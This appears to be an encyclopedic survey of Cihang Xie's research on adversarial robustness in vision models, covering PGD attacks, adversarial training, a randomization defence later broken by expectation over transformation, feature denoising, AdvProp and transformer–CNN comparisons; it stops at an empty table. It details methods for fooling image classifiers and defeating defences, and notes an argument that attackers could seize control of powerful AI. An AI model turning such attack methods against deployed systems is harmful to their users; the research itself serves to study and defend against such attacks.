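# Cihang Xie's research on the adversarial robustness of vision and multimodal models

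## Adversarial examples and Xie's first attacks and defences, 2017 to 2018

Cihang Xie is a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who works on computer vision, particularly on keeping models accurate when their inputs differ from their training data. Xie began publishing on adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to mislead the model, as a doctoral student of Alan Yuille at Johns Hopkins University. In January 2021, the funder Open Philanthropy backed Xie's work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", with a recommended three-year grant to the university of $265,000. Open Philanthropy later added $114,000 to support two graduate students in the lab.

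Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), including Xie, briefly argue in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the kind of weakness that doctored photographs exploit matters for AI safety. They reason that AI systems will become more powerful, and that an attacker could use such weaknesses to take control of them.

### Adversarial examples and how to make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph of a king penguin that a standard image classifier labels a chihuahua after a change too faint for a person to notice.

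Researchers keep the change faint by setting a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 lets every value move up to 8 steps in either direction. The budget only roughly captures whether two images look the same to a person. For example, it rules out a slight rotation that no viewer would mind, because rotation changes many pixels by a lot.

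Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its trained weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge. Some black-box attackers can send the model images and see its answers. Others must build adversarial examples on their own model and hope that these also fool the unseen one. The ability of adversarial examples to carry over between models is called transferability. Kurakin and colleagues put the share that carries over anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

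An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one chosen wrong answer, which is much harder. Surviving targeted attacks is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than surviving untargeted ones, and accuracy figures from the two settings are not comparable.

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and on the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. One step is

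$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where x^t is the current image, y its true label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and α the step size. Π pulls the result back within the budget.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2. With these settings, a colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. PGD starts from a random point in that range, such as 125. If the gradient there is positive, the value rises by 2, to 127. If the gradient is positive again, the next step gives 129, which is outside the range, so the projection returns it to 128. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, changes all the pixels at once, and recalculates the gradient after each step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is older and needs less computation, makes a single jump of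 size ε, from 120 to 128, and so relies on the starting gradient holding for the whole distance.

### Adversarial training

The same attack can serve as a teacher. Adversarial training fits a model to adversarial examples made against it as it learns, and Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

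The inner part searches for the perturbation δ, within the allowed set S, that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss on those worst cases. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights on the altered images as though they were ordinary training data.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 required seven PGD steps before each weight update, so it took much more computation than ordinary training. The resulting network was 87.3% accurate on clean images, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training, and 45.8% accurate against a 20-step PGD attack.

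PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a better attack could lower the 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that it would not fall far. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is well short of a proof, but many defences of the period lacked evidence of this kind.

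### Attacking more than one label at a time

Xie's first paper on the subject, *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017), presented an attack on segmentation models, which label every pixel, and detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them. These models make thousands of decisions per image, while most earlier work had fooled classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. The method adds up the errors over all of these decisions and looks for one perturbation that makes as many of them wrong as possible.

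The attack worked about as well as on classifiers. One segmentation network's score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 65.49% to 4.09%. One detector's average precision fell from 69.14% to 5.92%. As a control, the team randomly shuffled each perturbation and added it to the image again. The scores stayed close to their original values, at 65.47% and 68.68%, so the damage came from the precise arrangement of the changes rather than from noise as such.

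If an attack depends on the exact arrangement of pixels, moving the image slightly before it reaches the model might be enough of a defence to stop the attack.

### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (ICLR 2018) proposes a defence that puts two random operations in front of an existing classifier and needs no retraining. The defence first resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels a side. It then pads the image with zeros to 331 by 331, placing it at random within the frame. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image, and the attacker cannot know which one the classifier will receive.

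Xie and colleagues tested the randomization on images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, using only images that all their networks classified correctly. On unaltered images, the randomization reduced accuracy only slightly, from 100% to between 97.3% and 99.3%, depending on the network. They then tried three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the randomization, one prepared for a single fixed pattern, and one prepared for 21 fixed patterns at once. The table gives the remaining accuracy for Inception-v3 (an ordinary network) and for an adversarially trained network, against FGSM with ε = 10 and against the Carlini-Wagner attack, an iterative method that searches for the smallest change that fools the network.

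| What the attacker prepared for | Inception-v3, FGSM | Inception-v3, Carlini-Wagner | Adversarially trained, FGSM | Adversarially trained, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 52.4% | 96.9% | 94.3% | 98.8% |
| One pattern | 51.8% | 97.4% | 95.2% | 99.1% |
| 21 patterns | 32.8% | 62.9% | 87.9% | 86.1% |

Randomization raised Inception-v3's accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0% to 96.9% with almost no extra computation, which looked remarkable. But the bottom row should have caused concern. When the attack targeted 21 patterns instead of one, Inception-v3's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 62.9%, and there was no obvious reason for the decline to stop at 21. The paper dismissed an attack on all 12,528 patterns as "computationally impossible" and unlikely to converge.

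### Second place in the 2017 competition

Xie's team also entered the defence in a contest that Google Brain organized at the NIPS 2017 conference. Independent teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organizers ran them against one another on 5,000 secret images, with perturbation budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16. Xie's team combined the randomization with the adversarially trained network and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns per image. This entry came second of 107 defences, with an average accuracy of 92.4% over 156 attacks. The same network without randomization scored 77.3% and came 56th.

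This result is an average over many attacks, most of them weak, so it is poor evidence of how the defence would perform against a determined opponent. Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most. By that measure, Xie's entry scored 25.2% and the winner 11.8%. The highest score, 53.6%, went to the entry that finished 24th.

The public release of the adversarially trained network also complicates the comparison with 77.3%. Tramèr and colleagues, who built the network, report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that they released it after the first round, so competitors could design white-box attacks against it. Those attackers knew the network but not the random layers in front of it. The top row of the table covers that situation, and the defence did better there than against an attacker who had prepared for 21 patterns.

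A few months after the competition, Xie's group used the same operations for attack. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) varied the image at random while building the perturbation, which kept the attack from overfitting to one network and made it transfer better to unseen ones. Against three leading competition defences and three baseline networks, the strongest version succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the method that had won the attack tracks. Against Xie's own competition entry, which had finished second, success rose from 45.7% to 69.8%, helped by the fact that the models used to build the examples included the network underneath that entry.

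### What remained after re-evaluation

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, including Xie and colleagues' randomization defence. They gave the attacker full knowledge of that defence except for the random draw, which is the situation it was designed for. Their attack reduced the defended Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.0%, compared with the lowest figure of 32.8% that Xie and colleagues had reported.

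They also did so under stricter conditions. Their budget was 8 steps, compared with 10 in the original test. The attack was targeted, and it counted as a success only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten random draws.

Their test did not cover the competition entry, which put the random layers in front of the adversarially trained network. That entry probably would not have resisted the attack much better. In the original paper, without the random layers, the adversarially trained network kept only 0.9% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and Mądry and colleagues had already judged this kind of training ineffective against white-box attacks.

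Why did the randomness give so little protection? An attacker who calculates the gradient for one random pattern gets a direction that is partly about the image and partly about that pattern. Suppose that, for a certain pixel, 65% of patterns say "brighter" and 35% say "darker", all with equal force. An attack that looks at one pattern goes the wrong way about a third of the time. An attack that averages 30 random patterns goes the right way more than nine times in ten, because the quirks of single patterns cancel out and the common part stays. The mathematics is one line:

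$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

Here t is a random resizing and padding, T is its distribution, and f is the classifier. The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, and a modest sample estimates that average well, so there is no need to go through all 12,528 patterns. Ten samples per step were enough against another defence in the same study, which randomly switched off parts of the network. Athalye and colleagues call the technique expectation over transformation. Drawing new patterns at every step also avoids the flaw they found in the original 21-pattern attack, which overfitted to those 21 patterns and failed on others.

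This works only if there is a common part, which the defence more or less guarantees. The defended network must classify ordinary images correctly under every pattern, so it has to respond to all the versions in much the same way. It therefore tends to have the same weaknesses on all of them.

### How to test a defence

Athalye and colleagues called the problem obfuscated gradients. A defence with this problem deprives the attacker of a useful gradient, but the adversarial examples still exist. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on them, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still gives the same classification, with randomized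 defences as one of its three types.

Signs of the problem include a single-step attack beating an iterative one, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, and an attack failing despite an unlimited budget, which would let it simply replace the picture. The randomization paper's table shows something close to the first sign. Under the 21-pattern attack, Inception-v3 kept 32.8% accuracy against one-step FGSM and 62.9% against the iterative Carlini-Wagner attack. The comparison is not exact, because Carlini-Wagner stops at the smallest change that works and so has little margin when the image shifts, but it was still a reason to look for a stronger attack.

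Athalye and colleagues mainly recommended testing every defence with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. They also argued against capping the attacker's computing time, since a defence that only slows attacks down has not made the model more robust. The exhaustive attack described as "computationally impossible" may well have been impractical, but the attacker never needed it. Athalye and colleagues did credit Xie's team with publishing its complete source code, which lets others check its claims.

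Xie's next defence, feature denoising, relied on adversarial training with PGD. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested it against white-box attacks of up to 2,000 steps.

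## Feature denoising and AdvProp, 2018 to 2020

Feature denoising started when Xie and colleagues, working at Facebook AI Research, compared a convolutional network's feature maps for clean images with its maps for attacked versions of the same images. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image, producing a stack of feature maps at each layer. Each map is a grid of numbers, high wherever the layer responds to a certain pattern. For a clean photograph of a digital clock, the map was active mainly on the meaningful parts of the picture. After an attack that made the network classify the image as "space heater", the same map was also active across irrelevant regions.

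The attacker can change each pixel only slightly, but the resulting change in the features has no such limit and grows from layer to layer until spurious activations overwhelm the real ones. The evidence for this was mostly visual. Xie and colleagues found it hard to compare the amount of noise between networks, because adding a block to a network tends to rescale all its features.

### The denoising block

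Their remedy was a small block that sits between existing layers and smooths the feature maps. Its core is an averaging operation called non-local means, which comes from photo restoration:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

Here x_i is the list of feature values at position i, f measures how similar two positions are, and C(x) is a normalizing factor. Each position's new features are an average of the features at all positions in the map, weighted by similarity. In the simplest version, f is the dot product of the two feature lists and C(x) is the number of positions.

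Suppose a feature map has four positions, three with the features (1,0) and one with (0,1). Each of the three has a dot product of 1 with itself and with the other two, and 0 with the fourth. The sum of the features weighted by these dot products is (3,0), and dividing by four gives (0.75, 0). The isolated feature at the fourth position matches only itself, so it shrinks more, to (0, 0.25).

An isolated signal may of course be genuine, such as a small object. The block therefore does not simply replace the features with their averages. It passes the averages through a 1×1 convolution, a learned remixing of the values at each position, and adds the result to the original features through a residual connection:

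$$z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

The network learns W during training, and W determines the balance between removing noise and keeping signal. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy against a 100-step attack fell from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the residual connection the network did not train. The best version used softmax weights instead of plain dot products, which makes the averaging almost the same computation as attention in a transformer.

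### Results on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues added four blocks to the convolutional network ResNet-152 and trained it only on adversarial images, made with 30 steps of targeted PGD at ε = 16. Training even the plain ResNet-152 this way took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs. The tests also used targeted PGD at ε = 16, with a target drawn at random from the 1,000 classes. The earlier method in the table is adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its adversarial version.

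| Defence | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | not reported |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training only | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The denoising blocks added about 3 points, but the baseline without them already had most of the improvement over the earlier method. Xie and colleagues credited this partly to their implementation of adversarial training, although the earlier result also came from a different network, Inception-v3.

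The 27.9% was a questionable reference point. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released logit-pairing models with up to 1,000 steps and cut their accuracy to 0.6%. The method's inventors replied that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased models.

The 3-point gain seems to come from the denoising rather than from the larger network. Blocks with only the 1×1 convolution did worse than every version with a denoising filter, and so did four ordinary extra blocks. In networks trained on clean images, the denoising blocks made no difference beyond the usual variation between training runs.

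The method also won the defence track of the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, a black-box contest with a perturbation budget of 32. Scoring was much stricter than in the 2017 contest, which used averages, because an image counted only if the model correctly classified all 48 attackers' versions of it. The winning entry, a different network with denoising blocks throughout, scored 50.6%. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and everyone else scored below 10%. Xie and colleagues applied the same rule to the five best attacks from 2017, and adversarial training again accounted for most of the accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1% without denoising blocks, 46.4% with four and 49.5% with blocks everywhere.

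Adversarial training made the networks more robust but much less accurate on clean images. The denoising network's accuracy was 79.08% after ordinary training and 65.30% after adversarial training. The plain ResNet-152's accuracy fell further, from 78.91% to 62.32%.

### Untargeted attacks

The white-box figures come from targeted attacks, which are easier to defend against than untargeted ones, and they depend heavily on the targets being chosen at random. Random targets were common in ImageNet tests at the time. Athalye and colleagues had also used them, but to show the strength of attacks rather than defences.

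In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2019) compared targeted and untargeted attacks on Xie and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-152, which had no denoising blocks. With ten attack steps, the model's accuracy was 52.5% against attacks with random targets and 17.1% against untargeted attacks. With 100 steps, it was 41.7% and 7.3%, respectively.

A random target usually has nothing to do with the picture. A small change can make a network mistake a terrier for a similar breed, but making it answer "space heater" takes a large one. An attacker who must hit a random target will often reach the limit on allowed changes while the network still classifies the photograph correctly, which counts as a success for the defence. Wang and Zhang suspected that the training also helped, since the network was both trained and tested on attacks with random targets.

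In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network gives any wrong answer, on the denoising network itself, using 1,000 test images. At ε = 16, it kept 7.5% accuracy, compared with 6.3% for the baseline, a difference of 12 images. At ε = 4, with networks that Qin's team trained themselves, accuracy was 38.9% with the denoising blocks and 39.7% without. These results suggest that the blocks give little or no extra protection against untargeted attacks, while adversarial training gives a good deal at the smaller budget. Qin and colleagues also doubted that ε = 16 is a sensible test, because the changes were no longer imperceptible at that budget and some images contained visible parts of other objects.

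### AdvProp

Most users of a classifier would not accept a drop of nearly 14 points on ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) asked whether adversarial examples could raise clean accuracy instead. Their method, AdvProp (short for adversarial propagation), uses adversarial examples for data augmentation rather than defence. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images to help prevent overfitting.

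In a first experiment, the team trained EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, on adversarial examples and then fine-tuned it on clean images. It reached 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.3 points higher than with ordinary training, but the smaller EfficientNet-B3 scored 0.2 points lower. The fine-tuning may have overwritten some of what the networks had learned. Training on both kinds of image at once seemed better in principle, but earlier attempts had lowered accuracy on clean images.

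Xie and colleagues blamed batch normalization. A batch normalization layer subtracts a feature's mean μ over the current batch of training images and divides by its standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 2 and variance 1 on adversarial ones. An equal mixture has mean 1 and variance 2, with 1 of the variance coming from the spread within each group and 1 from the distance between the groups. This mean and variance match neither group's, so a batch normalization layer that uses them centres neither group. Before the scale and shift, the clean mean becomes (0 − 1)/√2, or about −0.71, and the adversarial mean becomes about +0.71.

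Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, had already found that mixing clean images into adversarial training reduced robustness. A ResNet-152 trained on both kinds of image kept 20.9% accuracy against a 2,000-step PGD attack, compared with 39.2% when trained on adversarial images alone. They proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains. Giving each kind its own normalization layers raised the accuracy of the network trained on both to 38.3% under the same attack.

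AdvProp likewise gives every batch normalization layer an auxiliary twin for adversarial images. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images and run PGD against the network with the auxiliary layers in use, which produces an adversarial copy of each image.
2. Pass the clean images through the network with the main layers in use, and compute the loss.
3. Pass the adversarial copies through with the auxiliary layers in use, and compute the loss.
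4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

The convolutional filters and all other shared weights learn from both losses, while each set of normalization layers learns only from its own images. In symbols, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta_{\text{main}}, x, y) + \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta_{\text{aux}}, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where θ_main and θ_aux are the same network with one or the other set of normalization layers. The second term is ordinary adversarial training. At test time the auxiliary layers are gone, so the finished network is no larger or slower than a normal one. The attacks are much weaker than in feature denoising, with ε between 1 and 4 and at most five steps in the main experiments.

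### What AdvProp gained

AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%, and the larger EfficientNet-B8's from 84.8% to 85.5%, which was then the best result without extra training data. EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp also beat a network that had 9.4 times as many parameters and was trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

The gains were larger on three harder test sets. ImageNet-C contains images with 15 kinds of corruption, and its score is an error rate, so lower is better. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 difficult but unaltered photographs. Stylized-ImageNet removes the original textures and keeps the overall shapes. The table gives the results for EfficientNet-B7, including a control trained on the same mixture of images but with shared normalization layers.

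| Training of EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 84.5% | 59.4% | 37.7% | 21.8% |
| Mixture, shared layers | 85.1% | 56.0% | 40.4% | 25.1% |
| AdvProp | 85.2% | 52.9% | 44.7% | 26.6% |

For this network, the separate layers added only 0.1 points on ImageNet, but they account for about half of the gain on ImageNet-C and more than half on ImageNet-A. They helped other networks far more. ResNet-152, for example, lost 2.0 points on ImageNet with shared layers and gained 0.8 with separate ones.

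Larger models benefited more. EfficientNets smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points on ImageNet, and those larger than B4 gained at least 0.6. The smallest, B0, did better with a one-step attack at ε = 1 than with five steps at ε = 4, possibly because it lacked the capacity to learn from harder examples.

AdvProp probably doesn't make the finished network resistant to attack. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with two sets of normalization layers on CIFAR-10. Using the adversarial set, the network was 82.77% accurate on clean images and 51.33% accurate under a ten-step attack at ε = 8. Using the clean set, which corresponds to the one AdvProp keeps, it was 94.91% accurate on clean images and 0.32% accurate under the same attack.

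### The cost, and Fast AdvProp

AdvProp needs about seven times as much computation as ordinary training. For every image, the network makes one forward and backward pass to learn from the clean version, five to build the adversarial copy and one to learn from the copy. In the follow-up *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022), Xie's group tried to match the computation of ordinary training by simply cutting a ResNet-50's AdvProp training from 105 rounds through the data to 15. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 66.8%, compared with 76.2% from ordinary training.

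Fast AdvProp instead uses a one-step attack and makes adversarial examples from only a fifth of the images, which reduces the computation to 1.2 times that of ordinary training. It also borrows a technique from Shafahi, Xu and colleagues' *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), using the same backward pass to compute changes to both the pixels and the weights, so the network also learns during the attack. Training for 87 rounds instead of 105 then brings the total computation down to the ordinary level.

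Recycling the gradients initially raised training accuracy on adversarial images to 88.0%, above the 73.3% on clean images, even though adversarial images should be harder to classify. Mei and colleagues traced this to batch normalization, which leaked information between images in the same batch, and fixed the problem by shuffling the adversarial images between GPUs.

The final version reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet and cut the error on ImageNet-C from 58.5% to 56.4% without extra computation. Full AdvProp reached 77.0% accuracy and cut the error to 52.0%, so the final version achieved about a third of the full method's error reduction on ImageNet-C.

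### The dispute over separate normalization

A second batch normalization layer duplicates both the statistics (μ and σ) and the learned scale and shift (γ and β). Xie's two 2019 papers attributed the benefit to the separate statistics. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by duplicating one part at a time and measuring accuracy against AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks.

| What clean and adversarial images have separately | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
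|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Statistics | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Scale and shift | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Both | 46.19% | 23.14% |

A separate scale and shift alone matched or nearly matched the full method. Separate statistics did almost as well at the smaller budget but much worse at the larger one.

Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the evidence for two domains. Xie and Yuille had plotted the statistics from the two sets of layers and found that the statistics clearly differed. But the two sets also had different scales and shifts, which change the features that reach later layers. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and shifts for clean and adversarial images, the statistics nearly matched. So the invented example above, with its gap of two standard deviations, considerably exaggerates the mismatch.

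They propose instead that the network has two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, which conflict when every parameter is shared. If so, other ways of easing the conflict should work too. To test one, they kept a single set of normalization layers and penalized the network for giving different outputs on an image and its adversarial version. Accuracy against AutoAttack at ε = 16 rose from 0.48% to 23.60%.

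These experiments measured robustness on a small data set, while AdvProp aims for clean accuracy on ImageNet and uses weaker attacks, so they undermine the explanation for AdvProp more than its results. Mei and colleagues had already acknowledged, citing other work, that the separate scale and shift might be the more important part. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) still accepts the original explanation that mixed statistics are the problem, but objects that nobody can tell at test time whether an image is adversarial, and so which layers to use. It proposes removing batch normalization instead.

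Researchers have since extended AdvProp to object detection, contrastive learning and training with very large batches. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) adapts AdvProp's separate layers for defence by keeping the layers for adversarial examples at test time instead of those for clean ones.

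## Transformers, convolutional networks and larger-scale training, 2020 to 2024

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) achieved a larger gain than feature denoising by replacing only the activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. Feature denoising, a bigger change to the network, had added only about 3 points to what adversarial training had already achieved, which had suggested that a network's design matters much less than its training.

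### The kink in ReLU

The usual activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Adversarial training uses this slope both to build the adversarial examples and to update the weights. If a unit's input is −0.01, the slope is 0 and no gradient passes through the unit, although a tiny change to the image could switch it on.

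A function called parametric softplus follows nearly the same curve without the jump:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha x}), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With α = 10, the slope is about 0.48 at −0.01 and 0.52 at +0.01. Xie and colleagues first used this slope only to calculate gradients and kept ReLU in the forward pass. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step PGD at ε = 4 and tested it with 200-step PGD.

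| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Building adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Putting softplus into the network itself raised robust accuracy further, to 38.7%. SiLU, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)), performed best in these tests, with 42.3% robust and 69.7% clean accuracy and no extra computation.

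Unlike ReLU, SiLU and softplus also give nonzero outputs for negative inputs, so smoothness might not have been the cause. To check, the team designed a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3%. They also tested ELU, which is smooth only when one of its parameters equals 1. Raising the parameter to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points, compared with 0.5 points for a variant that stays smooth.

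Neither more training nor a deeper network made up for the kink in ReLU. Adding a second attack step during training raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, while training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points. ResNet-152, a ReLU network three times as deep, reached only 39.4%. The choice of activation function therefore mattered a good deal, but its benefit came from making adversarial training work better.

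Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy less in larger networks. EfficientNet-L1 with SiLU was 82.2% accurate on clean images and 58.6% under attack. Ordinary training of the same network gave 84.1% on clean images, a difference of 1.9 points, compared with 7.1 for ResNet-50. These results are for small perturbations. At ε = 16, which the feature denoising tests used, the attack defeated the smooth ResNet-50 completely. On CIFAR-10, softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU, and Xie and colleagues left the reasons open.

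### Transformers under attack

By 2021, vision transformers had begun to rival convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention, a learned weighting of every patch against every other, to combine information across the whole image. Several studies had concluded that transformers were also more robust than convolutional networks.

Bai, Mei and colleagues, including Xie, considered those comparisons unfair in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021). The studies typically compared a transformer with 86 million parameters with a ResNet-50 with 25 million, and the two models also differed in training data, training length and data augmentation. Bai's team instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, and the models reached almost the same clean accuracy (76.9%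 and 76.8%). They varied the remaining differences in the training recipe, such as the optimizer and the augmentation, one at a time.

They measured robustness with PGD and with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, an attack that searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's prediction, and a black-box attack based on random search. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so researchers cannot accidentally weaken it when they test their own defences.

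Without adversarial training, both ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S fell to 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4. With adversarial training, DeiT-S reached 40.3% against 100-step PGD, compared with 32.3% for ResNet-50. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU activation with GELU, the smooth activation function DeiT-S uses, removed the difference.

| Adversarially trained model | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
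|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The table also supports the earlier work on smooth activation functions, which had tested ImageNet models only with PGD. The gain from GELU is 9.1 points under AutoAttack and 8.0 under PGD, so it is not an artifact of PGD being the weaker attack.

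The activation function was the only part of the transformer recipe that helped, although Bai and colleagues describe the result as convolutional networks adopting "Transformers' training recipes". ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimizer and became unstable with the transformer's strong augmentation. DeiT-S also had only about 4% robust accuracy against a five-step attack until the team introduced the augmentation gradually over the first ten rounds of training, which raised it to about 44%.

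Augmentation did determine which model was more robust in a different test, in which the attacker pastes up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when trained with two of the transformer's augmentation methods. One of them, CutMix, pastes parts of one training image into another, so the model trains on images similar to those this attack produces.

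### Shifted data

Robustness to attack is separate from robustness to shifted data, meaning images that differ from the training set but were not designed to fool the model. The transformer kept its lead on shifted data. The "best mix" in the table is the best combination of optimizer, learning-rate schedule and augmentation that Bai and colleagues found for ResNet-50.

| Model and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet |
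|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, transformer's recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best mix | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0% | 13.0% |

Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures" were the key, not the training recipe. But the recipe mattered more in their results than this conclusion suggests. The best mix closed over half of the gap on ImageNet-C and about a third of it on ImageNet-A. A substantial gap remained, and a larger convolutional network did not remove it. After 300 epochs, DeiT-S scored 19.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with 17.6% for a ResNet-101 with twice as many parameters and similar clean accuracy.

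They also trained a ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's outputs, but it reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A. A hybrid that fed the features of a small ResNet into a small transformer did better than ResNet-50 but worse than DeiT-S. These experiments suggest that DeiT-S's advantage comes from its architecture, but they don't show that attention is responsible, because a transformer differs from a ResNet in several other ways.

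### Borrowing from transformers without attention

Xie's group tested those other differences a year later. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, started from ResNets with depth-wise convolutions, which filter each feature map separately and so make large filters affordable. They matched the networks to DeiT-S in computation and trained them all with DeiT's 300-round recipe. Then they borrowed three features of transformers:

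- The first layer cuts the image into separate 16 by 16 pixel patches, where a ResNet uses overlapping filters.
- The filters inside the network grow from 3 by 3 to as much as 11 by 11, so that each position draws on a wider area, a little as in attention.
- Each block keeps one activation layer and one normalization layer instead of three of each.

The table shows the effect of adding the changes one after another to one of their four networks. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet's objects, such as paintings, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

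| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
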